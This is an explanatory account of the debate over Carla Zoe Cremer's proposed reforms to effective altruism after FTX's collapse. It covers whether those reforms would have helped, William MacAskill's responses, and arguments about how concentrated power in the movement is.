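Donors own their money, so a plan to take control of it without their consent would fail. But their ownership is no objection to Cremer's request that funders explain who decides and why, or to her proposals for protecting whistleblowers and disclosing conflicts of interest. Gloor thought that even asking funders to explain themselves was unfair, because it put a special burden on people for trying to help everyone, while those who did nothing escaped scrutiny. A commenter called Jason replied that EA had meaningfully contributed to Bankman-Fried's rise, so outsiders who might be harmed by the next mistake had a right to ask.

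### Whether the reforms would have helped with FTX

On 3 January 2023, in joshcmorrison's thread, Kulveit wrote that most of Cremer's reforms were bad or useless and clearly would not have prevented or influenced the FTX disaster. He thought it was poor reasoning for a critic of EA to claim vindication from a scandal when her criticisms had mostly been about other things.

His case is strongest on whistleblowing. An FTX employee who knew of the fraud already had protection under American law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers rewards worth millions of dollars. An EA scheme could hardly have offered more. The scheme would have had to pass any report of the fraud straight to the authorities, and Kulveit thought the main difference would have been to put effective altruists at the centre of events. But an earlier collapse might also have spared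 some customers their losses. Neel Nanda, another commenter, guessed that only four people at FTX and Alameda knew of the fraud, and had not heard of anyone who seemed likely to have come forward.

Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, replied the next day with different whistleblowers in mind. She asked whether it was true that people had warned against Bankman-Fried in a private chat for EA leaders, and that several organisations had turned down FTX's money without saying why. If the reports were true, people who were making plans around FTX grants might have learned of those doubts through a whistleblowing scheme inside the movement. But the doubts would have been about his character or his business, and would have fallen far short of evidence of fraud.

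It is also hard to see how EA's leaders could have found the fraud by checking. *Proposals for reform should come with detailed stories*, a Forum post from the weeks after the collapse, argues that any proposed reform should be realistic, worth doing given what people knew at the time, and accompanied by a plausible account of how it would have led to a better outcome. The post applies this test to the idea that the people Bankman-Fried wanted to run his foundation should have demanded an audit. FTX had already had audits. A stricter one would have given its managers time to hide the evidence, and if the prospective staff had refused to work without one, he could have hired others.

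Jason saw a similar problem with collective control over which donations to accept. Each organisation decides for itself whether to take a donor's money. He argued on 4 January that someone would have to keep a blacklist to enforce a collective refusal, and that whoever kept it would gain the kind of power Cremer wanted to spread out.

FTX had done some of what Cremer recommended on funding. David Manheim, a former FTX regrantor who said this made him biased, called its regranting programme the biggest push to decentralise funding there had ever been in EA. The Future Fund also gave the movement a second large funder besides Open Philanthropy. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, replied that a few people at FTX had still decided that most of the money would go to longtermist work, whatever freedom the regrantors had within it.

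Cremer agreed that FTX's regranting was good, though as far as she knew nobody had collected data on how well it worked. She didn't think FTX's failure counted against the idea. Regranting spreads out decisions about where money goes, but every FTX regrantor's budget came from the same exchange, so they all lost their budgets at once.

She also conceded that FTX had not proved her measures right. She wrote that they were standard safeguards against misconduct in big bureaucracies, and not her own ideas. She argued that asking only whether they would have stopped this disaster was too narrow, because reducing risk doesn't mean eliminating it. With the safeguards in place, perhaps fewer people would have taken the money, or more cautious people would have had a say in whether to take it. This is a reasonable defence of safeguards in general, but it is almost impossible to test against a single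 case.

The reforms seem more likely to have limited the movement's exposure to a fraud than to have prevented one. An organisation that got 80% of its budget from the Future Fund, and nothing from outside EA, would have lost that 80% when FTX collapsed. If it had replaced half of its Future Fund money with money from outside EA, it would have lost 40%. But Cremer's target did not guarantee this, since it treated all EA funders alike. An organisation funded half by FTX and half by Open Philanthropy could have met it by replacing only Open Philanthropy's money, and would have remained just as exposed to FTX. Kulveit thought the only real way to have much less FTX money in the movement was to accept less of it, which was a hard choice when the fund seemed to be reducing dependence on Open Philanthropy.

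The larger reforms would probably also have come too late. FTX failed less than a year after Cremer's Forum post, and she had allowed five years for both collective grant-making and the cut in EA funding. Only the quicker measures, such as disclosure and a way to raise concerns, could have been working by then.

The danger of relying on Bankman-Fried was visible before the collapse, even though the fraud was not. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes a pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, who warned in September 2022 that attacks on the image of Bankman-Fried, FTX or cryptocurrency could tarnish EA too. One commenter on the "detailed stories" post wanted a body that would rate donors much as GiveWell rates charities, including on how likely their money was to disappear. With such ratings, grantees could still have accepted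 FTX's money but made backup plans. This proposal fits the FTX case better than anything on Cremer's lists, though the commenter had the benefit of hindsight.

Cremer's proposals were too brief for anyone to weigh their costs properly. *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform* estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 words on each proposal, or about 12 to 18 hours of paid work, would be enough to set out its likely costs and benefits and which organisations it would affect.

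## How MacAskill responded, from the 2022 meeting to the present

Cremer had told funders that she would write out the reasons for her proposals only if somebody showed interest. MacAskill had publicly invited criticism and promised to consider suggestions, and in February 2022 she took her list of proposals to him. By her account, he neither accepted nor rejected it, and it led to no changes.

### The meeting in February 2022

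According to Cremer's article in Vox, her proposals to MacAskill included encouraging people to disagree with leaders like him and letting many people decide on grants. After they talked for an hour in his office, she emailed him and his team at the Forethought Foundation a list of steps for testing decentralised decisions, especially about grants. In a January 2023 Forum comment, CarlaZoeC said the steps were meant to produce some data and prototypes, and to check some of her own claims. She offered advice and help, but wanted them to employ someone else to lead the project.

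Cremer wrote in Vox that MacAskill told her the movement's leaders held quite a diversity of opinion. In the Forum comment, she wrote that he said he was busy and would forward her email to his team. She invited them to get in touch with any questions and "never heard from anyone again".

These accounts are compatible, but MacAskill is not known to have given his own account, so it is unclear whether he forwarded the email or whether his team read it and decided against it. His remark about a diversity of opinion may have been a polite refusal, but it may also have been true.

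Some other effective altruists disliked the proposals. Soon after FTX collapsed, commenters on a Forum post called *Some important questions for the EA leadership* discussed why MacAskill hadn't adopted them. Habryka, who had assessed grants for EA Funds, guessed that MacAskill thought none of them were very good, and said many would be "catastrophic if adopted". Another commenter asked whether it was MacAskill's job to push reforms through the whole movement, since he was a philosopher who wrote books about EA, not its chief executive.

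Cremer's email asked for a trial and for someone to run it. MacAskill's answer would be a good response to a request that he reorganise EA, which she didn't make. She never thought he was solely at fault, and says she argued against that view in several interviews with journalists who wanted her to endorse it. Her complaint was that he could easily have delegated the work, which seems fair. Even a short email turning her down would have let her try someone else.

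Cremer also contributed to the stalemate. She didn't see why she should work out the details in public when no particular organisation had asked for them. MacAskill's team therefore had a list with almost no supporting argument, while she waited for them to ask for more.

### What he said after FTX collapsed

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote in a Twitter thread that if FTX had misused customers' money, he would "have much to reflect on". He also wrote that he had thought people's worries about the misuse of EA ideas were speculative, and that he "was probably wrong".

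Cremer tweeted that she was "very annoyed" that it had taken a disaster to prompt a rethink. She wrote that months earlier, in MacAskill's office, she had proposed whistleblower protections, openness about funding, and bottom-up control over risky donations. She later explained that she was reacting to tweets in which he said he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority.

That is Cremer's description, and what MacAskill wrote about the misuse of EA ideas doesn't go that far. He admitted that he had underrated a danger, but not that Cremer's safeguards would have dealt with it. Someone could commit fraud to donate the proceeds even if every EA charity had excellent rules on conflicts of interest.

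When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared Cremer's Vox article on the Forum, MacAskill didn't join the discussion. Kulveit argued there that large investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank had billions at stake and still missed what was happening at FTX, so nobody should expect the typical grant recipient to have done better. Griffes replied that prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and had known FTX's staff for years, far longer than any investor's checks would take. This is a good argument against leaders such as MacAskill, but a much weaker one against people who had merely applied for a grant.

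Other readers asked about a story in the article unrelated to FTX. In 2019 someone leaked Cremer a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism for scoring attendees at its conferences on qualities including integrity, IQ and "being value-aligned". When she confronted the person behind it, he told her that the Centre had dropped the idea, and he agreed that the community should be told. According to Cremer, it never was, which would make this another case in which someone in the movement agreed with her but did not follow through. One commenter pointed out that charities commonly keep databases on their supporters, though another doubted that these included estimates of IQ.

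MacAskill explained his long public silence about FTX in *Personal reflections on FTX*, from April 2024. Effective Ventures had commissioned an independent investigation from the law firm Mintz, and Mintz strongly opposed his speaking publicly. As he remembered it, the lawyers told him that his draft was right at the point where they would consider resigning if he posted it, because it might influence other witnesses' accounts. Effective Ventures generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but couldn't share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to judge for himself. Mintz had finished its report by December 2023. He then travelled for two months and recorded podcasts about FTX in March.

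This is a good reason for saying little about Bankman-Fried in 2023. It is a weaker reason for not saying what happened to Cremer's email, although the lawyers might have thought any warning to EA's leaders was relevant. Despite the investigation, he wrote at length that June about how EA should be run.

### Who is in charge of effective altruism

In the June 2023 post, MacAskill argued that EA was in "the worst of both worlds" because many people saw it as a single organisation and blamed it as one, but it lacked the tight coordination and clear lines of authority that a single organisation can have.

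MacAskill openly acknowledged that effective altruism was concentrated in some respects. Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for building the movement, and its share of all EA funding was higher. Anyone who wanted to start a large movement-building project, costing $1 million a year or more, probably needed its support. Effective Ventures housed most of the movement-building work. About 30 senior people usually met once a year at an invitation-only gathering, and MacAskill listed 17 people, including himself, as senior figures.

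The 70% may be somewhat too high. Luke Ding, a donor, commented that his own gifts came to more than three times the total that MacAskill's source listed for all "other donors", but he agreed that Open Philanthropy provided the large majority.

On the other hand, MacAskill wrote, nobody owned EA or felt responsible for all of it. Anyone could use the name, and organisations made their own plans. He called the movement a "do-ocracy", in which people who want something done are expected to do it themselves. His example was the Global Challenges Project, whose founders thought the Centre for Effective Altruism was doing a poor job with some student groups and set up their own organisation to do better. But Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave them the money. It was willing to pay for competition, which is to its credit, but the founders still needed its approval.

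MacAskill concluded that when something goes wrong in EA, there is often nobody whose job it was to prevent it, and that when someone says "EA should" do something, little is likely to happen unless they address a particular person or project. He was nervous about writing this because he expected readers to think that he and other leaders were disowning responsibility.

His explanation fits many Forum posts but not Cremer's proposal. She had gone to a particular person, who had invited suggestions, and followed up with specific steps. He also wrote that the list of worthwhile things to do is very long, and that what is usually missing is someone with the desire, ability and time to take one on. That explanation fits her case better, since Cremer didn't want to lead the trial and MacAskill said he was busy.

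In a footnote, MacAskill distinguished several kinds of responsibility by imagining a child drowning in a pond. A lifeguard is formally responsible for saving the child, and so is anyone who wades in and says "I've got it covered". Someone who merely could help has a different kind of responsibility. MacAskill added that someone whose attempt to help keeps others from helping is in much the same position as the lifeguard.

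By these standards, he was not responsible for reforming EA, since he had never agreed to do it. He had promised only to try to consider suggestions and, by Cremer's account, to pass hers on. He may also have unintentionally discouraged other efforts, because someone who believes the right team has her proposal has less reason to take it elsewhere.

### How his proposals compare with hers

On balance, MacAskill favoured less centralisation, though he was very unsure. He thought a central body could deal better with people who behave badly, and he expected that it would be easier to decentralise later than to centralise later. But he also thought that competition tends to improve organisations, and that a movement that defers to its early thinkers may get stuck with their mistakes. Above all, he doubted that anyone could centralise EA further, since no central body could stop people from ignoring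 its plans and still calling their work EA. His worry about deferring to early thinkers resembles Cremer's complaint in Vox that young effective altruists deferred to senior ones for fear of sounding stupid.

His practical suggestions overlapped with the lists in *EA Structural Reforms* in several places.

| Cremer's proposal | MacAskill's post of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | No proposal |
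| Name funders and report conflicts of interest | No proposal, though he wanted core organisations to say what they were and were not responsible for |
| Halve reliance on EA funders within five years | More large donors and more giving by ordinary members, with no target |
| Decide grants collectively | A new regranting programme, run by Open Philanthropy or another large donor |
| Hold debates instead of friendly interviews with leaders | A wider range of public figures, and no opening or closing talks by him at the main EA conferences for the time being |
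| Be more open about leaders' meetings | A description of the annual meeting and a list of senior people |
| Let members vote each year on their worries, and promise to address the top ones | A continuing survey to find out which services the movement lacks |
| Fund independent critics to investigate EA | An organisation to monitor and reduce major risks to EA |

The middle rows differ more than they appear to. Cremer wanted the new money to come from outside EA, whereas MacAskill hoped for more donors who shared its aims. An organisation could follow his advice and still get all its money from effective altruists.

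MacAskill's regranting programme would let more people choose grants, but a large donor would have to set it up and could keep final approval. One Forum commenter pointed out that the FTX Future Fund had kept a veto over its regrantors, so they influenced where the money went but didn't really control it. Under Cremer's plan, a vote would decide which grants to make.

MacAskill and Cremer also disagreed about who should gain power inside organisations. MacAskill expected about half of the projects in Effective Ventures to become separate legal entities within a year or two, and welcomed this partly because it would give them more autonomy. Cremer had suggested that directors should stop making the main strategic, funding and hiring decisions. Breaking up Effective Ventures spreads power among more organisations, but a director can still make all of those decisions in each one.

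MacAskill moved some way towards Cremer's position on his own role. He planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures' British charity after 11 years, and to distance himself from the idea that he was "the" face of EA. He admitted that before *What We Owe the Future* came out he hadn't realised how many people saw him as EA's spokesman, and that coverage of the book had made the problem worse. Cremer had criticised the book's campaign because a few people had decided on it in the movement's name. MacAskill was concerned about how the campaign affected people's view of EA, and did not say that members should have had a vote on it.

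MacAskill credited several people by name or linked to their posts, but he didn't mention Cremer. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that she influenced him. He had also advised the Future Fund, so he would have known about regranting without her.

### Whether power was still too concentrated

Michael Plant, an effective altruist who had applied unsuccessfully to join the board of Effective Ventures, thought MacAskill's own description contradicted him. Plant argued that if one organisation provided most of the money and another ran the central institutions, power was concentrated in a very small group, whatever anyone's formal title. He scored EA about eight out of ten for centralisation and guessed that the environmental and feminist movements would score two or three, though he admitted that putting such things on a scale was silly.

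Commenters replied that he was treating money as the only thing that mattered, when organisations made most decisions themselves and Open Philanthropy didn't often pressure them. But a funder may not need to give orders, because a director who expects to lose most of the organisation's budget by displeasing its main donor can work out what to avoid. Cremer described fears of this kind among her reviewers.

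Commenters on *Some important questions for the EA leadership* had already discussed another kind of informal power. MacAskill had texted Elon Musk to suggest that Bankman-Fried might join him in buying Twitter, and passed on an estimate that $8 billion to $15 billion was "maybe possible" with financing. Habryka thought MacAskill had made a bad mistake by vouching for Bankman-Fried, but that no rule should stop influential people from talking privately. Another commenter objected that MacAskill's words carried weight because of his place in EA, and that the deal could have used up money meant for the movement's causes. MacAskill could do this without holding any office that authorised him to arrange such a deal, which makes it hard to judge power in EA by who is formally in charge.

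Plant's remedy was narrower than Cremer's. He wanted to turn the Centre for Effective Altruism into a society like the American Philosophical Association, whose members pay a fee and elect its officers. The society would run shared services such as conferences, while Open Philanthropy would still spend its own money as it liked.

EA Norway already worked in a similar way. Its members voted on the board and could put requests to it at a yearly assembly. But according to its former director, from 2018 to 2021 the members' fees roughly covered the cost of the assembly, and most of the organisation's money came from a Centre for Effective Altruism grant. The board raised money for the director's salary from private donors, to diversify its funding and to plan further ahead than the Centre's grant periods allowed. If the two organisations fell out, EA Norway could then return the grant and still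 have one employee. Jason, who also commented on Cremer's proposals, argued that a larger members' society would face the same problem, because it would either have to satisfy the big donors or lack the money to do much.

Other critics thought Plant had confused democracy with decentralisation. They argued that open-source programmers are highly decentralised but rarely vote, while an elected leadership might feel entitled to direct the whole movement. This is a fair objection to some of his wording, but it doesn't address his complaint that members couldn't remove the people who ran the central institutions.

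MacAskill did not reply to Plant there, but he told Jason he agreed that decision-making power was the most important dimension of centralisation. He estimated that EA was "in the middle" on that dimension, while Plant and Cremer thought it was near the top.

### What has changed since

Several changes match items on Cremer's lists, but none can be traced to her. Shortly after MacAskill's June 2023 post, a commenter called Austin, from Manifold Markets, announced a new regranting programme. He said that the Future Fund had inspired it and that his company had received a $1 million regrant from that fund.

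Some safeguards existed before the main arguments about FTX. Kulveit wrote in January 2023 that many EA organisations already had whistleblower protection, but he thought it had made no difference to FTX. Habryka reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, had stopped letting its advisers keep grants off the public record. He guessed that EA Funds still distributed about a fifth of its money privately, mostly to individuals who strongly preferred privacy. This is less openness than Cremer wanted, though publishing every grant would be worse for people with good reasons for privacy.

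Zachary Robinson, chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity, published a review of the reforms Effective Ventures made after FTX's collapse. The organisation also decided to spin out all of its projects and wind itself down, which went further than MacAskill had predicted. That ended the arrangement in which one pair of charities housed most of the movement-building work, but it did not bring in new donors or give members a vote.

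Open Philanthropy still supplied most of effective altruism's funding in 2023. Even if there are more organisations with separate boards, they can still depend on the same donor.

MacAskill has discussed FTX in interviews since then, including one with Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking, in which they also discussed whether AI should become EA's main or only focus. Cremer made her later proposals in the Vox article. She wanted Open Philanthropy to fund a new organisation to study how groups make decisions. Local EA groups would try out online debates about global risks, think tanks would hold citizens' assemblies, and the new organisation would collect the results and share them with researchers. It would also use its own grants to test ways of spreading out funding decisions. She expected some of the experiments to fail and waste money, and said the results would show how she was wrong.
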